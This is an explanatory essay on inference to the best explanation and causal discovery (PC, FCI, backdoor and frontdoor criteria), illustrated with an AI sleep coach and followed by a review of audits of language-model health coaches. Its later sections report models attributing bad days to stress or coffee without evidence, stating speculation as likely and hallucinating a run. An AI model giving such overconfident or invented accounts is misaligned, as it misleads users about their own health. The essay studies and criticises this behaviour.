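Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* gives an example of a poor set of candidate explanations. Someone hears scratching and little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They consider three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and the cheese having come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but nobody should believe it, because the list does not include a mouse.

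Later writers have stated the missing premise in different ways. In *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) state it as the claim that no explanation people haven't thought of is as good as the best one they have. *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection* (2021) attributes to van Fraassen the much stronger view that the truth is always more likely to be among the hypotheses nobody has formulated. The argument above needs only that nobody has given a reason to think the list probably contains the truth.

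In the coffee example, last night's log raises the chance that the cause is on the coach's list from 30 percent to 42 percent. Evidence can raise that chance above one half, as it would for the user who rarely has late coffee. To find out whether it has, the coach has to include the catch-all in the calculation and judge how likely the log would be if the catch-all were true.

Van Fraassen considers the reply that people often have to choose among the hypotheses they have. He answers that circumstances can force someone to act on the best available option, but not to believe that it is a good one. A walker facing death from exposure may sensibly jump a crevasse that she will probably not clear. Similarly, the user might reasonably skip tonight's late coffee on a 42 percent chance, since that is a small sacrifice. The coach doesn't have to tell them that coffee ruined last night.

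Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, made the most influential reply. He compares the position van Fraassen describes to expecting Jones to win the Olympics when all one knows is that Jones is the fastest miler in Britain. He accepts that a ranking alone would often be too little. A doctor deciding whether to give a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it beats the other drugs. But Lipton denies that people are limited to rankings.

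Lipton argues that people can compare a hypothesis with its own negation, for example "X is a cause of this" and "X is not a cause of this". One of the two must be true, so nobody has to think of every rival. Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing. If someone comes home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "there was a break-in" explains the scene and "there was no break-in" doesn't. Almost any hypothesis that explained the evidence would therefore beat its negation if we judged them by explanatory merit.

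Probabilities avoid Dellsén's problem, because "it was not the coffee" can have a probability without being an explanation, as the catch-all in the table does. Lipton's reply therefore works for the coach only if it has estimates of how often unrecorded causes spoil this user's sleep and how often late coffee appears in the log when they do. The log may contain the second estimate, but the first is the prior that was hard to find.

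Lipton also argues that scientists can rank hypotheses reliably only if the true one is often among those they consider. They judge new theories using background theories, which were themselves chosen through earlier rankings. If those rankings had rarely included a true theory, most background theories would be false and would distort the ranking of new ones.

Dellsén replies that "reliable" ranking can mean two things. It can mean ranking theories by how well the evidence supports them, which scientists can do even when their background theories are badly wrong, because evidence can mislead. It can also mean ranking theories by how close they are to the truth, but we shouldn't grant that scientists always do this. Geologists once had good evidence that the continents were fixed, and the evidence favored continental drift only after discoveries on the ocean floor.

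This part of Lipton's reply gives little help to a sleep coach, whatever its merits for science. Scientists can test a theory's predictions and drop the theory if those predictions fail. The coach rarely gets feedback on whether its explanation of a particular night was correct, so it has no record of successes suggesting that its list usually contains the cause. Lipton's more modest suggestion, to infer the best explanation only "if the Best is Sufficiently Good", suits the coach better. Without the catch-all, though, coffee would get 100 percent and pass any such test.

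### Language models and unmentioned causes

A language model that explains a single night from a log faces a similar choice about causes the prompt doesn't mention. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students whose answers came from an earlier experiment. Each problem described two independent causes of one effect. In one problem, high urbanization and low interest in religion could each cause high socio-economic mobility. The models and students rated from 0 to 100 how likely one of the causes or the effect was, given information about the others. The problems gave no probabilities, so there were no correct answers, but the ratings show what each model or student assumed.

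To recover these assumptions, the researchers fitted a formula to each set of answers:

Pr(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are each 1 when the corresponding cause is present and 0 when it is absent. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause, when present, produces the effect. The background term b is the chance that something unmentioned produces it.

Setting b to zero has the same result as dropping the catch-all. Suppose coffee is the only listed cause present on a bad night. The chance that coffee was at work is then m/(1 − (1 − b)(1 − m)). If coffee spoils a night 20 percent of the time (m) and unmentioned causes do so 30 percent of the time (b), this chance is 45 percent. If b is zero, it is 100 percent, however weak coffee's effect is.

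Dettki and colleagues scored each participant by subtracting b from the average of the two strengths. Most models scored higher than the students, which means they relied more on the stated causes and less on background ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, came close to the maximum score of 1. A score that high is possible only if b is almost zero and the stated causes almost always work. A few models scored below the students when they answered directly, but roughly matched or slightly exceeded them when asked to reason step by step.

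Most models were also much more inclined than the students to reason by elimination. When the effect had occurred, they rated one cause as far more likely if the other was absent than if it was present. The students' ratings differed by only about 10 points. Elimination is sound when the list of causes is complete. The coach without a catch-all used the same reasoning to go from "no alcohol, no exercise" to certainty about coffee.

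A high score can come from strong stated causes as well as from a low chance of the effect without them. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the two. This earlier study compared the same students with four older models, using a slightly different formula. Putting the average fitted values into that formula gives a rough chance of the effect when neither stated cause is present. It is 23 percent for both the students and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 20 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 12 percent for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o clearly allowed less for unmentioned causes than the students did. The other two differed from the students mainly in treating the stated causes as stronger. The students' answers may also look more cautious than they were, because the students used a slider that started at 50, whereas the models typed a number.

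These results are consistent with the fault-tree experiments, because people can give too little weight to missing causes and still give them more than most models do. The models weren't necessarily wrong, either. Dettki, Wu and Rehder point out that their prompts didn't specify whether to ignore unmentioned causes, so a model could reasonably assume that the listed causes were the only ones. People who paste a sleep log into a prompt usually don't specify this either, and audits of coaching text examine what models write in that situation.

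## Causal sufficiency: assuming that no common cause is missing

Most methods for finding causes in data assume causal sufficiency, which allows causes to be missing as long as none of them affects two or more of the measured variables. This is weaker than assuming that every cause has been measured. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if every common cause of two or more variables in the set either belongs to the set or has the same value throughout the population.

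A log of coffee and sleep can therefore omit the neighbour's car alarm, which affects only sleep, but it must include stress, which affects both. The exception for constant values matters for personal data. A user's genes may influence both their taste for coffee and how well they sleep, but they are the same every night, so they can't make coffee and sleep vary together in that user's log. They could do so in a log pooled from many users, because genes differ between people.

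### From causes to independences

Two further conditions connect a causal graph to data. Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent of everything except its own effects once its direct causes are held fixed. Suppose coffee had no effect on this user's sleep, and the only arrows were stress → coffee and stress → bad sleep. Then, among days with the same stress, knowing how much coffee the user drank would not help predict their sleep. The condition applies only to a graph that includes every common cause. If an analyst left out stress and drew no arrow between coffee and sleep, the condition would wrongly imply that the two are unrelated in the log.

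Under the faithfulness condition, the data contain no independences beyond those that the Markov condition implies. This excludes effects that cancel exactly. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, imagines that smoking harms health directly but also leads people to exercise, which improves health. If the two effects balanced, smoking and health would be unassociated. The same could happen with the user who drinks less coffee when stressed. Leaving stress out of the log lowered the estimated effect of coffee by 10 minutes a cup, so if each cup really shortened that user's sleep by 10 minutes, coffee and sleep would be uncorrelated in the log.

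Scheines defends faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation would be a coincidence, and that scientists are reluctant to explain a regularity by luck. In a limited sample, however, near cancellation is hard to distinguish from exact cancellation. According to *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012), plain faithfulness is not enough when there is sampling error, and the stronger version that researchers assume instead implies fundamental limits for the PC algorithm.

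### How the PC algorithm draws arrows

The PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, infers a causal graph from tests of independence. It assumes causal sufficiency, the Markov and faithfulness conditions, a graph without cycles, and correct test results. It works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent, first with nothing held fixed, then with one neighbouring variable held fixed, then with two, and so on. Keep a record of what was fixed at each deletion.
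3. Find every chain X – Y – Z in which X and Z are not joined. If Y was not among the variables held fixed to make X and Z independent, draw X → Y ← Z.
4. Add any arrowhead whose absence would force a cycle or another pair of colliding arrows like those in step 3.

Causal direction comes from step 3. If Y is a common effect of X and Z, then X and Z can be independent until an analyst compares only cases with the same Y. If Y instead causes both X and Z, or lies between them in a causal chain, they are dependent until the analyst makes that comparison.

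In the variant where coffee is harmless and stress is hidden, suppose the algorithm receives a log of coffee, car alarms and bad sleep. Coffee and alarms are independent, but each is associated with bad sleep. The algorithm deletes the line between coffee and alarms without holding sleep fixed, so it draws coffee → bad sleep ← alarm. The arrow from the alarm is correct, but the one from coffee is false. Every test result was correct, so a longer log would produce the same graph.

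A hidden common cause of two variables can also create a false arrow to one of them from a third. Spirtes and colleagues imagine a chemist who knows that chemicals A and B form D through an intermediate, C, and suspects that they also form D directly. The chemist compares trials with the same concentration of C, finds that A and B still predict D, and announces that the direct reaction exists. But impurities in the reagents affect both C and D. Among trials with the same concentration of C, those with less A tend to have more of the impurities, so A and D are related without any direct link. A colleague later disproves the chemist's theory by blocking the step from C to D, after which A and B no longer predict D. For the same reason, if each cup does reduce the user's sleep, PC would leave a false direct line between the office's free coffee and sleep.

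### How FCI allows for hidden common causes

The Fast Causal Inference algorithm, or FCI, drops the assumption of causal sufficiency. It begins like PC but needs extra tests, because with hidden causes two variables may become independent only when the analyst holds fixed a variable that is joined to neither. It then puts a circle at both ends of every remaining line, and replaces a circle with an arrowhead or a plain end only where the independences require it. The result is a partial ancestral graph, whose lines have these meanings, provided that the selection of cases does not itself create associations:

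| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, perhaps through other variables. A hidden common cause may affect both as well. |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other. They are associated because of a hidden common cause. |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X. X may cause Y, they may share a hidden common cause, or both. |
| X o–o Y | The independences do not settle either end. |

For the log of coffee, alarms and bad sleep, FCI gives coffee o→ bad sleep ←o alarm. Scheines counts the graphs that fit three variables when the only independence is between two of them, as it is here between coffee and alarms. Only one graph fits under causal sufficiency, but ten fit without it, differing in where they place hidden common causes. In all ten, the third variable, here bad sleep, causes neither of the others. The log therefore supports the claim that bad sleep did not cause the coffee, but not the coach's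 claim that coffee caused the bad sleep.

Spirtes and colleagues did not know whether FCI always found every mark that the independences determine. *Towards Characterizing Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* (Ali, Richardson and colleagues, 2012) reports that it did not. The algorithm has since improved, and *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026) describes it as sound and complete, so any circles that remain with perfect data stand for marks that the independences do not determine.

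### Coffee and sleep alone

With only coffee and sleep in the log, FCI can output nothing more specific than coffee o–o bad sleep. Knowing that the coffee came first rules out bad sleep as the cause of the coffee, but the coffee could still have affected sleep, or stress could have affected both.

We can see why from the user's numbers. We keep the earlier rule for how stress affects coffee, but now assume that stress follows a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as before. Each row of this table describes a different possible truth about the user's sleep.

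| Minutes lost per cup | Minutes lost per unit of stress | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 150 |
| 5 | 40 | 400 |
| 15 | 0 | 600 |

In every row the user loses an average of 30 minutes of sleep a night, the variance of lost sleep is 1,050, and its covariance with coffee is 30. Together with the mean and variance of coffee, these figures completely describe two normally distributed variables. The three possibilities therefore produce the same distribution of data, however long the log runs, even though cutting one cup would gain the user nothing, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, depending on the row. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) likewise notes that the influence of a normally distributed hidden cause can trade off against a real effect without changing the observed data.

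Normal distributions make the example exact, but the problem is general. Any pattern of coffee and sleep could come from a hidden variable that fixed both each day, or from coffee influencing sleep with no common cause. To choose between these explanations, an analyst has to add an assumption, such as a particular shape for the noise, or run an experiment.

### Four variables that reveal a hidden cause

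With more variables, a log can sometimes show that a common cause is missing. Suppose that coffee is harmless, stress is hidden, and the log records free coffee at the office (A), cups drunk (B), bad sleep (C) and car alarms (D). With stress as L, the true graph is

A → B ← L → C ← D

The four measured variables have these relations:

| Pair | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Free coffee and bad sleep (A, C) | with nothing fixed, or with D fixed | whenever B is fixed |
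| Cups and alarms (B, D) | with nothing fixed, or with A fixed | whenever C is fixed |
| Free coffee and alarms (A, D) | with nothing fixed, or with only B or only C fixed | with both B and C fixed |
| A and B; B and C; C and D | never | always |

No graph on A, B, C and D alone fits this table. In such a graph, two variables are joined exactly when they stay dependent whichever other variables are held fixed, so the lines must be A – B – C – D. A and C are independent when B is not held fixed, so the lines from A and C must both point to B. B and D are independent when C is not held fixed, so the lines from B and D must both point to C. The line between B and C would then have to point both ways. A single arrow can't do that, and two opposite arrows would form a cycle.

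FCI resolves the conflict with a two-headed arrow:

free coffee o→ cups ↔ bad sleep ←o alarm

This shows that something outside the log affects both coffee and sleep, and that coffee does not affect sleep. It doesn't show that the hidden cause is stress. The inference works because the log contains a variable that affects coffee without otherwise affecting sleep, and another that affects sleep without affecting coffee. *Markov equivalence for ancestral graphs* (Ali, Richardson and Spirtes, 2009) gives a medical version, in which two randomized AIDS treatments take the places of free coffee and alarms. One treatment causes an infection as a side effect, the other affects a marker of disease progression, and the patient's unmeasured underlying health affects both the infection and the marker.

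The inference is unreliable in a log of realistic length. Suppose that each cup shortens the user's sleep by 5 minutes, and that free coffee adds one cup. Sleep should be 5 minutes shorter on free-coffee days. After 100 nights, the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 minutes, so an ordinary significance test would miss it about seven times in eight. FCI would then treat free coffee and sleep as independent and, if the other tests came out right, draw the two-headed arrow and wrongly rule coffee out as a cause. The user would need about 1,300 nights for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

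Tests of FCI give little reason to trust a single two-headed arrow. *FoundCause* (2026) hid 15 percent of the variables in 14 benchmark datasets and scored three methods on finding the pairs that shared a hidden cause. Such pairs were 1.9 percent of the total. FCI averaged 0.071 and the best method only 0.128, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The paper also tested the complete data and found that, on average, FCI's flags did not distinguish a hidden common cause from an observed one. A faster variant of FCI also performed poorly in the simulations of *Using Heteroscedasticity for Causal Discovery under Hidden Confounding* (2026) when hidden confounding was substantial.

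Data on four variables can sometimes also establish a cause. Suppose that car alarms and a partner's snoring occur independently and both shorten the user's sleep, and that neither helps to predict the next day's tiredness once the hours slept are known. Scheines shows that this pattern implies that short sleep causes tiredness, even without assuming causal sufficiency. If short sleep and tiredness had a hidden common cause, alarms would still be related to tiredness among nights with the same hours of sleep.

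Scheines reports that James Robins, co-author of the *Causal Inference* textbook, objects to a similar inference from three variables in a known time order. Robins believes that unmeasured confounders always affect epidemiological data, and would rather give up the faithfulness assumption than accept that there are none. His objection is strong for small samples, where a weak hidden cause may have no detectable effect.

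### When data can fix an effect

A causal quantity, such as the size of an effect, is identifiable if an assumed causal graph and unlimited data on the measured variables would together determine its value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised two well-known criteria for identifiability. Both use the notation do(x), which means setting the supposed cause to x instead of observing that value.

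The backdoor criterion applies when an analyst can adjust for measured variables Z that are not effects of the supposed cause and that block every backdoor path. Holding a variable on a path fixed blocks the path, unless two arrowheads meet at that variable. In that case the path is blocked until the analyst fixes the variable or one of its effects. The effect then follows from

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over z

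Suppose deadlines make the user drink more coffee and also cause stress, which spoils sleep but does not affect how much coffee the user drinks. The backdoor path is coffee ← deadline → stress → bad sleep. Adjusting for deadlines recorded in a calendar is enough to block this path, even though stress is unmeasured.

Suppose half of all days have a deadline, and the user drinks a lot of coffee on 80 percent of those days and 20 percent of the others. Bad nights follow 60 percent of deadline days with heavy coffee and 50 percent of those with light coffee. On days without a deadline, the figures are 30 and 20 percent. In the raw log, 54 percent of heavy-coffee days and 26 percent of light-coffee days end in a bad night, a gap of 28 percentage points. The formula gives 45 and 35 percent, so the effect of heavy coffee is 10 points.

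The frontdoor criterion can work even when nothing in the log blocks the backdoor path. It requires a measured variable M that carries the whole effect of X on Y. Nothing may confound X and M, and X must block every backdoor path from M to Y. Then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(m | x) Σ P(y | x′, m) P(x′)

where the outer sum runs over m and the inner one over x′, the possible values of X. Suppose a saliva test measures caffeine at bedtime, and coffee affects sleep only through caffeine. Each cup adds 20 units, and among nights with the same number of cups, each extra unit costs 0.25 minutes of sleep. Coffee therefore costs 20 × 0.25 = 5 minutes a cup, the true effect, even though stress is missing. The method would fail if coffee also disturbed sleep by sending the user to the bathroom, or if stress changed how quickly their body cleared caffeine.

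Without the calendar or the saliva test, the graph has coffee affecting sleep and hidden stress affecting both. The effect of coffee is not identifiable in this graph, because the three rows of the earlier table all fit the graph and give the same data, but have different effects. With the link from stress to coffee as stated, any effect between a gain of about 2 minutes of sleep per cup and a loss of about 32 is consistent with the log. If the strength of that link is also unknown, no value can be excluded.

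For a yes-or-no outcome, the data still limit the effect to a range. Suppose the calendar is missing in the deadline example. Half of all days had heavy coffee, and 54 percent of those ended in a bad night. Nobody knows what heavy coffee would have done on the other days, so if every day had heavy coffee, the share of bad nights could be anywhere from 27 to 77 percent. For light coffee, the range is 13 to 63 percent. The effect of heavy coffee therefore lies between a 36-point fall in bad nights and a 64-point rise. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) describes using an algorithm that derives bounds even when the graph is only partly known.

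### Causal sufficiency as an approximation

Almost nobody who has studied causal sufficiency believes it is literally true of ordinary data. Spirtes and colleagues call it "a common statistical fantasy", and *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes violations as inevitable because nobody can observe every variable. A defender can reply that no model is literally true, and that a nearly correct assumption should give nearly correct answers.

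The reply is sound for the size of an effect when the hidden causes are weak. Omitted-variable bias shrinks in proportion to the hidden cause's effect, so if stress reduced the user's sleep by 4 minutes instead of 40, the coach would estimate 6 minutes of lost sleep per cup when the truth was 5. *Mask2Cause* (2026) also found modest damage in simulations where a hidden variable drove four of the ten observed variables. The method's scores for false links among those four were 10 to 22 percent higher than for other absent links in a linear system, and only 1 percent higher in a nonlinear system.

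The approximation is less reliable for deciding whether an arrow exists. Suppose coffee has no effect on sleep and stress shortens sleep by only 4 minutes. The log then has a spurious slope of 1 minute per cup. With 100 nights of data, PC would usually miss this slope and correctly delete the line between coffee and sleep. With 10,000 nights pooled from similar users, it would almost certainly detect the slope and keep the line. As the amount of data grows, weaker hidden causes can lead PC to keep a false line.

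Causal sufficiency also fails as an approximation when the hidden cause is strong compared with the effect being estimated. In the original user's case, the hidden cause makes coffee appear three times as harmful as it is. When *CausalProfiler* (2025) hid 60 percent of the variables in simulated linear systems, estimates of average effects became significantly worse. According to the paper, methods that assume sufficiency can make arbitrarily large errors.

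A coach also has to consider which nights people ask about. Under the original rule, this user is stressed on half of all days, but on about 99 percent of the days before nights when they lose more than an hour of sleep. Ignoring stress might do little harm on an ordinary night, but a user is most likely to want an explanation for those bad nights.

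## How AI health coaches turn sensor data into causal stories

A language model can explain a bad night's sleep without estimating the effect of any possible cause. It receives a few days of sensor readings and a question, and writes a paragraph that fits them. Zhu and colleagues audited almost 15,000 such explanations and found that models routinely attributed unusual days to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal when the readings could not establish any of these.

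The sleep coach blamed coffee, which was recorded, for the effect of stress, which was not. The audited models often made a different mistake by naming an unrecorded cause with little evidence that it had been present. A model that always blamed stress would have been right about the tired user's night, but it would also have blamed stress when a user had a cold.

### Overreach and hallucination

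Epistemic overreach means implying more than the evidence can justify. It differs from hallucination, which most people use to mean something the model made up. In May 2026, Android Authority described a hallucination by Google's new health coach, which correctly cited a reviewer's sleep and the previous day's workout but also mentioned a five-mile run the reviewer had never taken.

Suppose the coach had said instead that the reviewer slept badly because of stress. Even if every figure was correct and the reviewer had been stressed, the coach would be claiming more than the data showed if a cold or a hot bedroom would have produced the same log.

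Hallucination and overreach can overlap, as when a coach invents a stressful meeting to support its story. Some researchers count any unsupported content as hallucination, which would make overreach a type of hallucination. A separate term is still useful because someone can check every fact in an explanation, find them all correct, and miss that they don't support the conclusion.

### How the audit worked

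Zhu and colleagues used phone and wearable records from three studies of US college students: StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience. They selected days when a student's activity, sleep or mood fell at least one standard deviation below that student's recent average. For each of these 829 days, they gave a model the student's usual levels and the records from that day and the two days before it.

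The researchers varied how much data the model received. The smallest set contained activity, sleep and self-reported mood. A larger set added signs of social contact and phone use, such as conversations, calls and screen time. The largest also included context, which was classes and assignment deadlines for StudentLife, and location and the university calendar for the other two datasets.

They also varied the instructions. Both prompts asked what may have contributed to the unusual day. The "bounded" prompt also told the model to use only the listed evidence, propose only causes it could trace to the data, acknowledge missing data and hedge when the evidence was weak. Instead of these hard rules, the "open" prompt had mild reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. People who ask an app why they slept badly don't usually add those reminders, so the open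 scores may understate how far models go beyond the evidence in ordinary use.

Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, answered every version. With three sets of evidence, two prompts and three models, there were 18 explanations for each day and 14,922 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions, each about one form of overreach. An explanation's score is the share of questions the judge answered "yes".

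| Kind of overreach | Questions | Example | Average score, open prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 3 | Treating a coinciding signal as the cause | 0.295–0.394 |
| Confidence | 3 | Presenting speculation as clear or likely | 0.232–0.263 |
| Diagnosis | 3 | Inferring burnout or anxiety | 0.167–0.220 |
| Missing context | 3 | Treating missing data as a sign that nothing happened | 0.017–0.035 |
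| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order | Almost 0 |

The ranges show the lowest and highest values across the three datasets. Models rarely got the order of events wrong. They usually described the unusual day correctly and then added a cause for it.

In one GLOBEM case, the record showed 25.67 hours of sleep for a day that the researchers' method had flagged as unusually poor sleep. A day has only 24 hours, so the figure was probably a data error. GPT-5-nano's response described the value as unusual for the student and suggested causes that the record did not support.

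### What the scores mean

Across all 16 questions, the open-prompt scores averaged between 0.139 and 0.168, or slightly more than two faults per explanation. These averages look low partly because four of the questions are about timing, and the models made almost no mistakes on those.

In StudentLife, the average explanation failed 39 percent of the causal questions, so at least 39 percent of the explanations must have contained a causal fault. The true share is higher if any faulty explanation failed only one or two of the three questions, but the average doesn't show how many did. By the same reasoning, the minimum is about 30 percent for GLOBEM and 33 percent for CollegeExperience.

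The bounded prompt reduced overreach in all three datasets:

| Dataset | Students | Days explained | Open prompt | Bounded prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife | 45 | 229 | 0.168 | 0.098 | −42% |
| GLOBEM | 237 | 300 | 0.139 | 0.083 | −40% |
| CollegeExperience | 150 | 300 | 0.142 | 0.090 | −37% |

Most of the improvement came from GPT-5-nano, which had the highest open-prompt scores. The bounded prompt cut its scores by about 60 percent in every dataset. Qwen's scores fell by only 6 to 18 percent. Llama's fell by 23 to 46 percent overall but rose in three combinations of dataset and evidence where they had been very low. The largest of these increases was 67 percent, from 0.016 to 0.026, or about one extra fault in every six explanations.

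### More columns but no more days

Giving models more evidence did not consistently help, as it should if they invent causes because they lack information. In StudentLife, the average open-prompt score barely changed as the evidence grew (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168). The average fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience, but these averages combine models that behaved differently. In GLOBEM, Llama's score dropped from 0.123 to 0.016 while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215.

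Zhu and colleagues suggest that extra context can either ground an explanation or supply material for a new story. A model given an assignment deadline can write about academic pressure, whether or not the student was worried about the assignment. StudentLife had the highest average scores and was the only dataset with students' own classes and deadlines. That fits the suggestion, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

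There is also a statistical reason not to expect much from the extra evidence, which added columns to a record that still covered only three days. Learning whether a student sleeps badly before deadlines requires comparing many nights before a deadline with many other nights, and three days are too few for that. With a dozen columns, though, the record will nearly always contain something else that changed on the bad day.

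### Why "may suggest stress" can still overreach

The bounded prompt told models to use phrases such as "may suggest" when the evidence was weak. Zhu and colleagues argue that such wording can still overreach if the record contains no evidence of stress. Saying that inactivity suggests stress implies that stress is more likely when someone is inactive. Suppose a student is stressed on 20 percent of days and is inactive on 30 percent of both stressful and other days. The chance of stress on an inactive day is still 20 percent, so inactivity is not evidence of stress. If the student were inactive on 40 percent of stressful days and 30 percent of other days, the chance would rise to only 25 percent.

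A reader can't tell from the word "may" whether the chance is 5 percent or 50. Naming only stress also implies that it deserves more attention than a cold or a noisy street, though either might fit the record equally well.

The researchers asked the models what *may* have contributed to the day, which invites speculation. They also told the judge to ignore common sense and outside knowledge, so it could mark down a sensible suggestion. These instructions are some reason to judge a model less harshly when it lists several possibilities and states that the data can't distinguish between them. They are a much weaker reason when it offers one cause, because the reader will probably take that as the answer.

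Telling a model to stay within the data also does little about confounding. Under the bounded prompt, models were not to claim that one thing caused another unless the data contained both. The tired user's log contains both coffee and bad sleep, so this rule would let the coach blame the coffee. The prompt also ruled out certainty about causes, but a hedged claim such as "the coffee may have spoiled your sleep" would still direct the user to the smaller cause.

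### How far to trust the audit

Two of the researchers independently scored 100 of the explanations. They agreed 75 percent of the time on whether an explanation overreached at all, and 86 percent of the time on individual questions. But chance agreement on individual questions would also be high, because most answers were "no". Two people who each answered "yes" to a random 12 percent of the questions would agree on about 79 percent of them.

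The two researchers' scores for the same explanation differed by 0.091 on average, more than the difference between the open and bounded prompts in any dataset. Random disagreements like these largely cancel out over thousands of explanations, but a consistent bias would not. For example, if the AI judge scores cautious wording too favorably, the bounded prompt would seem more effective than it is. The reported agreement figures don't rule out such a bias because they compare the researchers with each other, not with the AI judge.

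The audit provides stronger evidence that these models often give unsupported causes than it does for any exact rate. It covered only college students and small models, and it did not test how users react to the explanations. It also could not measure how often the explanations were wrong, because the datasets don't record the true causes, and some of the students the models described as stressed probably were stressed.

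### Why models supply a cause

The audit didn't test what makes models overreach. One likely influence is the question itself, because "Why did I sleep badly?" presupposes that the night had a cause and that the coach can find it. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested a related effect and found that when questions strongly presupposed a false claim, models left 37 to 70 percent of those claims unchallenged. The researchers also read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims, and in 57 percent of them the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty. But these questions presupposed particular false claims, not that a night has a discoverable cause. Both of Zhu and colleagues' prompts asked for contributing factors, so their audit has no neutral question for comparison.

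Models may also repeat stock explanations from their training text. People often write that stress ruined their sleep, and a model could repeat this without any sign of stress in the data. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (2026) includes a sample answer of this kind, about a user whose most tired days had followed longer-than-average sleep. The model correctly answered that sleep duration alone didn't explain the tiredness, then gave "stress, cognitive load" as examples of other causes.

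Indirect evidence suggests that models fall back on familiar relationships. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models how strongly two signals moved together in a real user's record. Some pairs, such as steps and active energy use, were almost bound to be related, while others, such as resting heart rate and stress level, could be judged only from the data. Although the two groups were matched for strength of association, GPT-5.4 was right 63 percent of the time on the familiar pairs and 15 percent on the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 and 94 percent, so a large gap is not inevitable. These results concern associations, and it is still a conjecture that familiar phrases in training text lead models to blame stress.

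For health coaches, the idea that human raters reward complete answers is also a conjecture. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that a standard benchmark can give a model that invents answers the same score as one that honestly declines to answer. Developers who optimize for such scores have little reason to train models to decline. To find out whether this makes coaches overreach, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a reward for saying that the data can't settle the question.

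### Later tests on larger models

Later studies include larger models but measure other things. Lee and colleagues tested 14 models on 4,084 multiple-choice questions about the records of 200 people, each with up to 500 days of data. Accuracy ranged from 19.6 percent for the smallest Llama model to 72.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Guessing would score 10 percent. Letting GPT-5.4 run Python code raised its accuracy from 51 to 71 percent.

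Newer models have since replaced these, and better arithmetic should make coaches' descriptions more reliable, but it wouldn't do the same for their causal claims. A model that correctly calculated the association between coffee and bad sleep would still attribute some of the effect of stress to the tired user's coffee.

The closest follow-up to the audit is *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026), in which GPT-4o and two smaller models wrote 4,500 summaries of synthetic menstrual-health records. Adding explicit rules to the prompt reduced the share of unsupported claims from 24 to 19 percent and the share of uncertain observations stated as definite from 30 to 26 percent, but it also made the summaries harder to read. Apart from mentions of pregnancy, which were mostly background explanations, the models almost never named an unsupported medical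 condition, even without the rules.

That result looks much better than the diagnostic scores in Zhu and colleagues' audit. These models may have done better because they were asked to summarize a record rather than explain it, which would fit the idea that "why" questions encourage overreach. But Ayadi and colleagues counted only named medical conditions, while the audit also counted claims about feelings, such as being overwhelmed.

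Benchmarks for health assistants don't always separate causal questions from descriptive ones. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026), a review of eight benchmarks, gives "How does my stress impact my workout performance?" as an example of correlation analysis. A user who asks this wants to know about an effect, but a model could pass a correlation test by reporting only that stress and performance are correlated.

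### ChatGPT Health and a decade of heart data

*Front-End Ethics for Sensor-Fused Health Conversational Agents* (Lee and Calvo, 2026) lists ChatGPT Health, WHOOP Coach and Oura Advisor among commercial products that discuss users' health data with them. A Washington Post columnist tried ChatGPT Health in January 2026, soon after its launch, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted his account under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

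The columnist connected ten years of records to ChatGPT, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for a simple score for his heart health. ChatGPT gave him an F. His doctor disagreed, and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the assessment "baseless". After the columnist added his medical records, the grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question several times, the grades ranged from F to B.

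ChatGPT had also treated a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate as a sign of his health and advised him to ask his doctor about it. When he had ChatGPT chart the readings, he saw large swings whenever he got a new watch, which suggests that the watches measured differently.

Here the unmeasured cause affected the reading, not the body. If a new watch reads five beats a minute too high, the user's recorded heart rate jumps the day they put it on and stays up. A coach that doesn't account for the change of watch will look for an explanation in the user's life, and in ten years of data it will easily find a new job or a drop in exercise at about the right time.

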